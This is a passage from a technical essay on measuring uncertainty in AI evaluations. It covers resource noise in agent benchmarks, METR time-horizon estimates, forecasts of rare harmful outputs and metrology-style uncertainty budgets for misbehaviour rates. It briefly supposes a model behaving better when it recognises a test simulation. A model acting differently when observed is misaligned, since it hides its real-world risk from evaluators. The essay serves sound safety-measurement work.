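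*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends running a judge at least five times before publishing a leaderboard score, even with a fixed model version and a temperature of 0. The regression models from NIST and UK AISI can then separate run-to-run variation from differences between questions, but they can't detect a fixed difference caused by the set-up if every run used the same one.

### Memory and time limits

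Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, measured a fixed difference of this kind. The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap. The Claude model, tasks and agent software stayed the same, but the success rate was 6 points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting.

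Crashes explain only part of this. Tripling the allowance cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but scores barely changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the cap cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Avoided crashes can account for at most 1.6 points of that increase, so most of it probably came from approaches that need more resources. In one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing large software packages, which used up the memory under tight limits. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch instead.

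The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resource settings are documented and match.

Time limits can matter more, so 3 points may be too low a threshold when time limits differ. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that relaxing both time and memory limits raised scores on the same benchmark by 5 to 10 points. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time. GPT-5.4's accuracy differed by about 20 points between two programs for running the agent, Codex and Terminus-2, but most of the gap disappeared with much longer time limits, so it was mostly due to speed.

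The company hosting the model can also cause fixed differences. When Epoch AI, a research group, tested open-weight models through several hosting companies, some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which the group counted as failures for this comparison. One host did not receive the setting for how much the model should reason, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same.

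Giving two models the same limits makes the comparison fairer, but a tight limit can still favour the model that works faster or uses less memory. An evaluator can check for this by running both models under tight and generous limits and seeing whether their ranking changes.

In a test for misbehaviour, crashes and timeouts can make a model look safer than it is. If 5.8% of runs crash before the model has done anything, and the evaluator counts them as good behaviour, a true misbehaviour rate of 10% is measured as 9.4%. It is better to report such runs separately.

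### Refining the grid

Engineers who simulate air flow have a standard way to estimate numerical error. They divide space into a grid of cells, calculate the flow in each, and repeat the calculation on finer grids. If h is the cell spacing and the grid is already fine enough, the result f approaches a limit f₀ smoothly:

f(h) ≈ f₀ + C × h^p

C is a constant, and p describes how quickly the error shrinks. Three results are enough to estimate p and f₀. Let f₁ be the result on the finest grid, f₂ and f₃ the results on the next two, and r the ratio between successive spacings. Then

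p = ln[ (f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁) ] / ln r

f₀ ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (r^p − 1)

The second line is Richardson extrapolation. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, applies it to the pressure recovery of an air inlet, a measure of how much of the incoming air's pressure the inlet preserves:

| Relative spacing | Pressure recovery |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96178 |
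| 2 | 0.96854 |
| 1 | 0.97050 |

The first refinement changed the result by 0.00676 and the second by 0.00196. The ratio of these changes is 3.45, so p = ln 3.45 / ln 2 = 1.79. The extrapolated value is 0.97050 + 0.00196 / 2.45 = 0.97130.

The grid convergence index (GCI), which Patrick Roache proposed in *Perspective*, turns this into an error band for the finest grid:

GCI = F × |(f₁ − f₂) / f₁| / (r^p − 1)

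F is a safety factor, 1.25 with three grids and 3 with two. Here the GCI is 0.10%, which covers only the error from the grid. Testing whether the equations describe real air requires validation against experiments, as in the section on simulated users.

Language-model evaluators can check for rounding error by rerunning a test at higher precision. If the score in FP32 is close to the score in BF16 and few individual answers change, rounding isn't a serious problem for that test. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so it may be practical only for a sample of the questions. LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

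The extrapolation doesn't work for language models, because it needs a result that changes smoothly. The NASA tutorial warns that it fails at shock waves, where the flow changes abruptly. A model's choice of token always changes abruptly, since a slight shift in the probabilities either leaves the token the same or replaces it with another.

Using higher precision for more of the computation can reduce agreement. Du and colleagues compared BF16 and FP16 answers from a small model and found that 41% were identical. Recalculating only the last step in FP32 when two tokens were nearly tied raised this to 63%, but recalculating one more operation as well lowered it to 44%. Agreement reached 100% only when everything ran in FP32. Larger changes in batch size don't necessarily produce larger differences either. Khatri found that batches of 4 and 16 differed about as much as batches of 4 and 8,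 so each batch size acts like a new random draw of rounding errors.

Applying the formulas anyway would give false confidence. Du and colleagues' scores were 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. With r = 8 for the finer rounding and p assumed to be 1, the extrapolated score is 28.1%, and the GCI gives an error band of about 0.4 points. But the two scores were close partly by luck. Nineteen answers changed between the formats, and if each was equally likely to change in either direction, the gap between the scores would have a standard error of 4.4 points.

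The FP32 score also may not be the right one. A finer grid brings engineers closer to the equations they want to solve, but users of a language model usually get answers calculated in 16 bits or fewer. If the evaluator wants to measure how often the released product misbehaves, its rounding errors belong in the measurement. Kadadekar therefore recommends testing refusals with the same software and batch settings that users will get.

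## Time horizons and rare failures: estimates read off a fitted curve

Richardson extrapolation estimates the result on a finer grid than anyone has run. Some AI safety estimates also depend on extending a curve past most of the data. Two examples are the time horizon, which describes how long a task an AI model can complete, and the forecast risk of failures too rare to show up in a test.

### The time horizon

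METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model has a predicted 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, not the time the model takes.

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person from about a second to at most 30 hours. A program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR pays people to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

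METR fits a separate logistic curve for each model:

log-odds of success = β × ln(h / t)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the log-odds of success are zero, so the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

As an invented example, suppose a model tries 20 tasks at each of four lengths, once each:

| Length | Successes | Fitted successes |
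|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 16.2 |
| 1 hour | 13 | 12.4 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 7.6 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 3.8 |

These results are most probable when h = 2 hours and β = 0.70, which gives an 80% horizon of only 17 minutes.

A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average over different tasks. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

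### Resampling families, tasks and runs

METR's data are nested. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model attempts each task several times. To get a confidence interval, METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which treats the data as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from them:

1. Draw families at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
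2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw runs in the same way.
4. Fit the curve to the new sample and record the horizon.

The interval is the middle 95% of the horizons recorded over many repetitions. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks has the same total weight as four single-task families.

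As on GAIA, repeated runs of a task usually have the same result, so resampling only the runs would make the interval far too narrow. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent given the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all fails, but the actual figure was 83%.

### Too few long tasks

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the suite has few tasks that the model usually fails, and finding where the fitted curve crosses 50% requires results on both sides of the crossing.

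The next table shows approximate intervals for the invented suite above, if the log-odds of success fall by 1 each time the length quadruples:

| True horizon | Longest tasks in the suite | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 16 hours | 1 to 4 hours |
| 16 hours | 16 hours | 5 to 48 hours |
| 64 hours | 16 hours | 7 to 570 hours |
| 16 hours | 64 hours (20 tasks added) | 8 to 33 hours |

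Adding the 20 new tasks at the existing lengths instead would narrow the second interval only to about 6 to 43 hours.

This approximation gives intervals that extend by the same factor in both directions, but the interval for Opus 4.6 extends further upwards than downwards. If a resampled data set has a slightly shallower curve, the crossing moves far beyond the longest task. The data therefore support the lower limit of 5.3 hours much better than the upper limit, which is more than twice the length of any task in the suite.

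A few tasks can also change the estimate a lot. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the 34 publicly available tasks lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a benchmark with five tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the change mainly shows how noisy a small suite is. The bootstrap does include this kind of error.

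METR has been open about running out of hard tasks. In its February 2026 progress report, it called its task suite "nearly saturated". When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

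### Errors in the human times

The bootstrap treats the human times as exact, but METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are disproportionately overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. This is the same regression to the mean as in the customer-service tests.

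METR used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation) to estimate how noise in the human times affects the horizon. SIMEX adds more random noise to those times, measures how the horizon changes, and extends the trend back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. But when METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon rose by between 0% and 150%, so METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

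Other corrections raise the estimates. METR averages human completion times over successful attempts only, which leaves out people who gave up and might have taken longest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

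The growth trend is more robust than the horizon estimates. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the time for horizons to double doesn't change. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of about 196 days with both the original and the expanded suite, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. An error that grows with task length would change it, though. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

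### The choice of curve

A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Each of these unexpected failures has a large effect on the fit and makes the curve shallower. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. This makes the horizon hard to defend as an estimate of performance on day-long tasks.

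METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that varied by a factor of 2. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model was best at predicting results on held-out task families. METR's published figures imply that this version gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

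Nguyen and Fithian relaxed a different assumption, that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They fitted a flexible curve shared by all models and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates did better than the shared-steepness logistic on all 12 measures of held-out accuracy.

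Most of that improvement came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the fitted curves are nearly the same over the range of the data. This agreement is weak evidence about longer tasks, because the relationship could become flat or steep again beyond 30 hours.

Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that METR's horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. According to Moss, hard tasks lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it.

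### METR's tasks and real work

The bootstrap draws only from METR's tasks, so it doesn't measure how a model would do on other kinds of work. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. METR also compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor, since an employee who already knows the project would be faster.

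Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that METR-style 80% horizons were 33 times as long as horizons based on work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those based on work inside Google. Naam converted scores from another capability index instead of using METR's measurements directly, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Some of the workplace tasks may also have been impossible. But even a tenth of that gap would be larger than most of the statistical errors above.

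### No failures in n trials

For rare misbehaviour, the result of a test is often zero failures. If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the upper bound is 0.3%, a rate that would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

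The bound assumes that the trials are independent, that test prompts resemble real ones, and that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates, and all the prompts from one template pass or fail together, there are only 50 independent trials and the bound is about 6%.

### Extrapolating the highest-risk prompts

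A prompt that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one if someone sends it again. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to get more information from a test without failures. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The method has five steps:

1. Draw m prompts from the same population as the prompts in deployment.
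2. Measure each prompt's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a specific harmful answer.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts with a higher score.
5. For n prompts in deployment, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(ln n + b) / a. Then convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

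The result is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts. In an invented example with 1,000 test prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001%, and one in 1,000 is above 0.01%. A line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, which gives a forecast of 1.7% for 100,000 deployment prompts. The worst of those prompts would then produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although sampling one answer to each test prompt would almost certainly have found nothing.

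The total risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the probability that a prompt would produce one specific harmful sentence.

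Estimates from the line through the highest scores were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error was a factor of about 20. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If this percentage and the average error were calculated from the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The errors averaged under 2 percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny, but an error of a factor of 1,000 still matters when millions of people use a model.

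The results were better in a smaller, more realistic test that sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error was a factor of 1.5. With this approach, the judge's false positives matter as they did in the antibody survey, and choosing the ten highest scores would tend to select prompts the judge gets wrong.

In all of these tests, the deployment set was at most about 1,000 times as large as the test set, and it had to be small enough for Jones and colleagues to generate themselves. They consider extrapolation to billions of prompts only slightly more demanding. The distance is only slightly greater on a logarithmic plot, but nobody has checked that the line stays straight that far.

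### When the tail changes shape

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the amount y by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the formula:

share of excesses no larger than y = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

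σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is negative, the scores have an upper limit. If it is positive, the tail is heavy, and extreme scores are more common. Jones and colleagues' straight line corresponds to ξ = 0. The next table fits three shapes to the invented example, and all three pass exactly through the two measured points.

| Shape of the tail | Worst of 10,000 prompts | Worst of 100,000 | Worst of 1,000,000 |
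|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = −0.2 (bounded) | 0.08% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| ξ = 0 (straight line) | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| ξ = 0.2 (heavy) | 0.8% | 17% | 71% |

Ten scores are too few to determine which row is right. Even under favourable conditions, an estimate of ξ from ten values has a standard error of about 0.3. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes more generally that only a small part of the sample is relevant to the tail, so even a large test may provide few useful data points.

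*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) adds that the test must include the kinds of task that score highest in deployment. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 is of an especially dangerous kind. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts would contain about 20. The fitted line would then describe only the other prompts, and its fit would not reveal the problem. In one of the paper's tests with natural prompts, the highest deployment scores were above the line, so the forecast was too low.

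Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when deployment prompts come from a different population. They note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, in which case past prompts are a poor guide to the worst future ones.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports successful forecasts for unseen prompts. It uses the share of tested prompts with a risk above a threshold to calculate the chance that at least one of n new prompts is above it. The formula is the same as for false positives in repeated jailbreak attempts. But the test used 30% of 7,725 prompts to forecast the other 70%, so the forecast set was only 2.3 times as large as the set it was based on. The prompts were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries. If paraphrases of the same query were in both sets, the forecasts were easier than they would be for new queries.

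### Fitting several curves

METR can improve its estimate by adding longer tasks, as the earlier table shows. A forecast for a billion prompts will always depend on the assumed shape of the tail, because nobody can run a test that large. In both cases, resampling doesn't resolve uncertainty about the curve's shape. Jones and colleagues give no intervals for their forecasts, and a bootstrap around their line would not account for the possibility that the tail bends.

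An evaluator can show this uncertainty by fitting several plausible curves. For time horizons, these could be a logistic, a shared-steepness logistic and a spline. For rare failures, they could be curves with different values of ξ. It makes sense to drop any curve that predicts held-out data clearly worse than the others, then resample separately for each remaining curve and publish all the estimates with their intervals.

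Holding out task families at random, as METR did, mostly tests the fitted curves at task lengths where there are many tasks. A more relevant test would be to fit the curves to tasks under two hours and compare their predictions with results on longer tasks. For rare failures, one could fit the tail to results from 1,000 prompts and check it on 100,000 before extrapolating to a billion.

The spread between curves is not a 95% interval, because the curves are not a random sample and may share an error. METR's alternative curves gave time horizons of roughly 8 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but they all used the same human task-completion times. When METR corrected four of the curves for noise in those times, the estimates moved closer together, to between 6.8 and 7.9 hours, and three of the four were below the original range.

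## A gauge block and a safety score: building an uncertainty budget

A single safety score can contain errors from the choice of questions, the judge and the simulation. Evaluators can estimate some of these errors from data, but can only make an informed guess at others. Metrologists combine both kinds of estimate in an uncertainty budget. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which represents the main international standards bodies, set out their standard method in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), better known as the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM).

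The GUM began as an attempt to end confusion over how to state measurement uncertainty. In the late 1970s, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures asked 32 national laboratories about the problem, and 21 replied. Almost all wanted a common procedure, but they did not agree on which one. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI evaluation is now in a similar state, with little metrology and many results that nobody can properly compare.

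### A 50 mm gauge block

A gauge block is a block of accurately known length that workshops use to check other instruments. In the GUM's example H.1, a laboratory measures a block of about 50 mm by comparing it with a standard block that has a calibration certificate. Materials expand when they warm up, so the target quantity is the length at 20 °C, and the measurement equation includes temperature:

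l = l_s + d − l_s × (δα × θ + α_s × δθ)

Here l is the length of the new block, l_s is the length of the standard, and d is the measured difference between them. θ is the new block's temperature minus 20 °C, and α_s is the standard's expansion coefficient. δα and δθ are the differences between the two blocks in expansion coefficient and temperature.

The laboratory's best estimate of both δα and δθ is zero, so the length is 50.000623 + 0.000215 = 50.000838 mm. The two terms stay in the equation because the true differences may not be exactly zero.

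The next step is to express each source of error as a standard uncertainty, which is a standard deviation. A Type A evaluation estimates it statistically from repeated observations. The laboratory averages five comparisons of two blocks. Single comparisons have a standard deviation of 13 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), so the standard uncertainty of the average is 13/√5 = 5.8 nm.

A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience. The standard's certificate gives an uncertainty of 75 nm, which is three standard deviations, so the standard uncertainty is 25 nm. For the temperature difference, the laboratory can only judge that it lies within ±0.05 °C. If every value between −a and +a is equally likely, the standard deviation is a/√3, which gives 0.029 °C.

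A sensitivity coefficient (unrelated to a judge's sensitivity) then converts each uncertainty into an effect on the result. This block grows by about 575 nm per degree, so an uncertainty of 0.029 °C contributes 16.6 nm to the uncertainty in its length.

| Source of error | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Effect on length (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the standard | Type B | 25 nm | 25 |
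| Measured difference | Types A and B | 9.7 nm | 9.7 |
| Difference in expansion coefficients | Type B | 0.58 × 10⁻⁶ per °C | 2.9 |
| Difference in temperature | Type B | 0.029 °C | 16.6 |
| Combined | | | 32 |

The second row combines the 5.8 nm with two errors of the comparing instrument. For independent errors, the combined standard uncertainty is the root sum of squares:

u = √(25² + 9.7² + 2.9² + 16.6²) = 32 nm

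Squaring the components gives the largest ones most of the weight. The standard block accounts for 62% of the variance, and even infinitely many repeated comparisons would only reduce the total uncertainty from 32 to 31 nm.

To get a range that probably contains the true length, the laboratory multiplies the combined uncertainty by a coverage factor, k. The product is the expanded uncertainty. A factor of 2 gives about 95% confidence if the errors are roughly normal and the components are well known. The laboratory wants 99% confidence and has limited data, so it uses 2.92 and reports 50.000838 mm ± 93 nm.

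The root-sum-of-squares rule treats the equation as linear near the estimates. The equation in Example H.1 contains products of uncertain quantities, so the rule is slightly inaccurate there. JCGM calculates that including the neglected terms raises the combined uncertainty from 32 to 34 nm.

### The same table for a misbehaviour rate

Here is an illustrative budget for a safety score, which reuses the judge and human labels from the Chatbot Arena section. The judge marks 24% of 1,000 outputs positive, and the corrected rate is 20%. Suppose also that the outputs come from simulated conversations, while the target quantity is the rate in real use. The measurement equation is then

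rate = (r + specificity − 1) / J + δ

where r is the judge's 24%, J is 0.70, and δ is the rate in real use minus the rate in simulation. The evaluator has no data from real use, but believes that δ is within 10 points either way. (The customer-service tests had gaps in success rates of up to 14 points between simulated and real users.) The best estimate of δ is zero, and its standard uncertainty is 10/√3 = 5.8 points.

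| Source of error | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty (points) | Sensitivity coefficient | Effect on rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of 1,000 questions | Type A | 1.35 | 1/J = 1.43 | 1.9 |
| Judge's specificity | Type A | 3.0 | (1 − 0.20)/J = 1.14 | 3.4 |
| Judge's sensitivity | Type A | 4.0 | −0.20/J = −0.29 | 1.1 |
| Simulator mismatch | Type B | 5.8 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Combined | | | | 7.1 |
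| Expanded (k = 2) | | | | 14 |

The result is 20% plus or minus 14 points, or 6% to 34%. Without the last row, it would be 20% plus or minus 8 points.

The two judge rows show that Type A and Type B describe how someone evaluated an uncertainty, not whether the error is random or systematic. A judge that wrongly flags a tenth of harmless outputs makes a systematic error, but the evaluator estimates its size statistically, from labelled examples, so its uncertainty is Type A.

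Type A evaluations are not always more reliable than Type B evaluations. A standard deviation calculated from ten observations is itself uncertain by 24%, and one calculated from three repetitions, as in Bloom's error bars, is uncertain by about 50%.

A budget is most useful for deciding what to improve:

| Change | Combined uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1 |
| Four times as many questions | 6.9 |
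| Four times as many human labels | 6.3 |
| Simulator mismatch within 5 points instead of 10 | 5.0 |

Adding more questions would barely reduce the uncertainty here, even though it is often the easiest change to make. Money would be better spent on finding out how the simulation differs from real use.

The factor of 2 also needs checking, because it assumes that no single non-normal component dominates. If simulator mismatch were the only error, doubling 5.8 would give about 11.5 points, more than the 10 the evaluator believes is possible. JCGM warns about this case. The effect is small in the full budget, where the exact 95% range is plus or minus 13 points instead of 14.

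The straight-line approximation is a bigger problem when J is close to zero, because the equation divides by J. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) describes the usual alternative, the Monte Carlo method. A computer draws a value for each input from its distribution, puts the values through the equation, and repeats this many times to find the spread of results. For a judge like the one in Fiedler's biology test, with a J of 0.09, the spread would be enormous, which would correctly reflect the uncertainty.

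### Errors that the components share

The root-sum-of-squares rule fails when errors are correlated. The GUM gives the example of ten resistors calibrated against the same standard, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. The resistors are connected in series, so their resistances add. The rule gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the total, but the correct figure is 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts all ten calibrated values in the same direction.

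The same thing happens when a developer averages ten safety tests scored by one judge. In the budget above, the two judge components combine to 3.6 points. If they were independent from test to test, averaging ten similar tests would reduce the judge uncertainty to 1.1 points. When all ten tests use the same judge and the same human labels, the judge uncertainty stays at 3.6 points.

For two components whose effects on the result are u₁ and u₂, with correlation r, the rule becomes

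u² = u₁² + u₂² + 2r × u₁ × u₂

Bloom and Petri can use the same model to play the user and to judge the transcript, so a single misunderstanding could affect both the simulation and the specificity. If those two errors had a correlation of 0.5, the combined uncertainty would be 8.4 points instead of 7.1. If they tended to cancel, with a correlation of −0.5, it would be 5.5. An evaluator can't determine this correlation from the separate components and would have to change the shared model and see how the result changes.

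The opposite mistake is to count an error twice. For example, random variation in the judge's verdicts is already part of the first row, so it shouldn't get its own row.

### Correcting a suspected bias first

JCGM assumes that people correct every significant bias they know about before they draw up the budget. For each of these biases, the budget then contains only the uncertainty of the correction. The evaluator knows which way the judge errs, so leaving the judge's raw 24% uncorrected and widening the interval to cover 20% would be bad practice.

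This also applies to a bias whose size is only a guess. Suppose the evaluator suspects that the model behaves better because it recognises the simulation, and judges that the rate in real use is between 0 and 10 points higher. Limits of 10 points either way would then be wrong. JCGM suggests moving the estimate to the middle of the range, which raises the result by 5 points to 25%. The remaining mismatch is 5 points either way, with a standard uncertainty of 2.9, and the combined uncertainty falls to 5.0. It falls because the evaluator claims to know more, and if the claim is wrong, the correction makes the result worse.

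The budget can't include a bias that nobody suspects, and such a bias is most likely to be in the human labels. The largest component for the gauge block came from its standard, which had a certificate stating its uncertainty. A judge's standard is a set of human labels, which usually has no such certificate, and the budget above treats the labels as perfect. In the earlier example, labelling mistakes on 5% of outputs moved the corrected rate from 20% to 23%, a shift almost as large as the specificity component.

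### Yes-or-no verdicts

The GUM's method applies to quantities, such as a length or a misbehaviour rate. A verdict that one transcript is deceptive is a nominal property, the metrologists' term for a category without a natural order, and it has no standard deviation in the usual sense.

Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, propose an extension for classifiers in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*. A classifier would report a probability for every possible category instead of naming just one, and people could summarise the uncertainty from those probabilities or use them in a later calculation. Their two test cases are classifying land cover from satellite data and detecting an irregular heartbeat with wearable devices.

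They list five sources of uncertainty in a prediction: errors in the training data, inputs that could belong to more than one category, the choice of model, the model's fitted parameters, and errors in the new input. All five have counterparts in a language-model judge, although an evaluator who uses a commercial model can investigate only some of them.

To apply the proposal to a judge, suppose the judge gives 200 of 1,000 transcripts a 90% probability of deception and the other 800 a probability of 2.5%. The expected number of deceptive transcripts is 180 + 20 = 200, or 20%. If the probabilities are right and the errors are independent, the standard uncertainty of the share among these transcripts is only 0.6 points. But if only 70% of the first group are deceptive, the true share is 16%, and the error of 4 points is more than six times the stated uncertainty. The earlier section on safety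 classifiers gives good reason to expect this kind of overconfidence, so evaluators would need to check the probabilities against human labels.

Bilson and colleagues also discuss using a threshold to turn a quantity into a category. Metrologists have a standard for deciding, for example, whether the mercury in a water sample is within a legal limit. That standard treats the limit as fixed, but a threshold that researchers chose from experience adds its own uncertainty. Bloom's cut-off of 7 out of 10 is such a threshold. An evaluator could recalculate the rate with cut-offs of 6 and 8 and include the difference in the budget.

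### Experts' budgets tend to be too small

The largest component in the illustrative budget is a guess, and people tend to guess ranges that are too narrow. In typical experiments, 20% to 45% of true values fall outside ranges that people gave as 98% certain, when only 2% should. Experts make this mistake too.

Physicists have underestimated the uncertainty in their own measurements. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff (2012) compared older measurements of constants such as the speed of light with newer, more precise ones. They calculated a surprise index, which is the share of new results more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old result. If the old uncertainties had been right and the errors normally distributed, the index would have been about 2%. New values often fell outside the old error bars.

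These physicists knew their equipment well and had good reason to look for mistakes. An evaluator's belief that a simulation's score is within 10 points of the score in real use has much less support. If the difference could be as large as 20 points, the combined uncertainty in the example would be 12 points instead of 7.1.

JCGM's partial remedy is to state how reliable each guess is. In the gauge block example, the laboratory considers its limits for the temperature difference reliable only to about 50%, so it gives that component two degrees of freedom, the same as a standard deviation from three readings. Treating the simulator mismatch in the same way leaves the safety budget with about four degrees of freedom. The coverage factor for 95% then rises from 2 to 2.78, and the expanded uncertainty rises from 14 to 20 points, which gives a range of 0% to 40%. I think this is a fairer summary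 of what the evaluator knows, although the 50% is also a guess.

### Comparison between laboratories

A better remedy is for someone else to measure the same thing. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, pointed out that a laboratory often bases its error estimate on repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions. Such control keeps the laboratory's own peculiarities constant, so they don't show up in its repeated results. Comparison with a second laboratory can reveal them because its peculiarities are different. JCGM recommends that laboratories exchange standards or reference materials to test their uncertainty estimates and find unnoticed biases.

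The test itself is simple. Each laboratory publishes a result, x, and a standard uncertainty, u, and one calculates

z = (x₁ − x₂) / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If the budgets are complete and the errors independent, z should rarely be above 2 or below −2. Suppose two institutes measure the same model and get misbehaviour rates of 20% and 35%. If each budget includes only sampling and judge errors, which combine to 4.1 points per institute, the magnitude of z is 2.6 and at least one budget is probably missing something. If each also includes 5.8 points for its own simulator, the magnitude falls to 1.5 and the results are compatible.

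Agreement between laboratories is weaker evidence of accuracy when they share methods. Two institutes that use the same simulator and judge could both report a rate of 20% when the true rate is 35%. Laboratories can also influence each other's results. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 km/s below the one accepted today.

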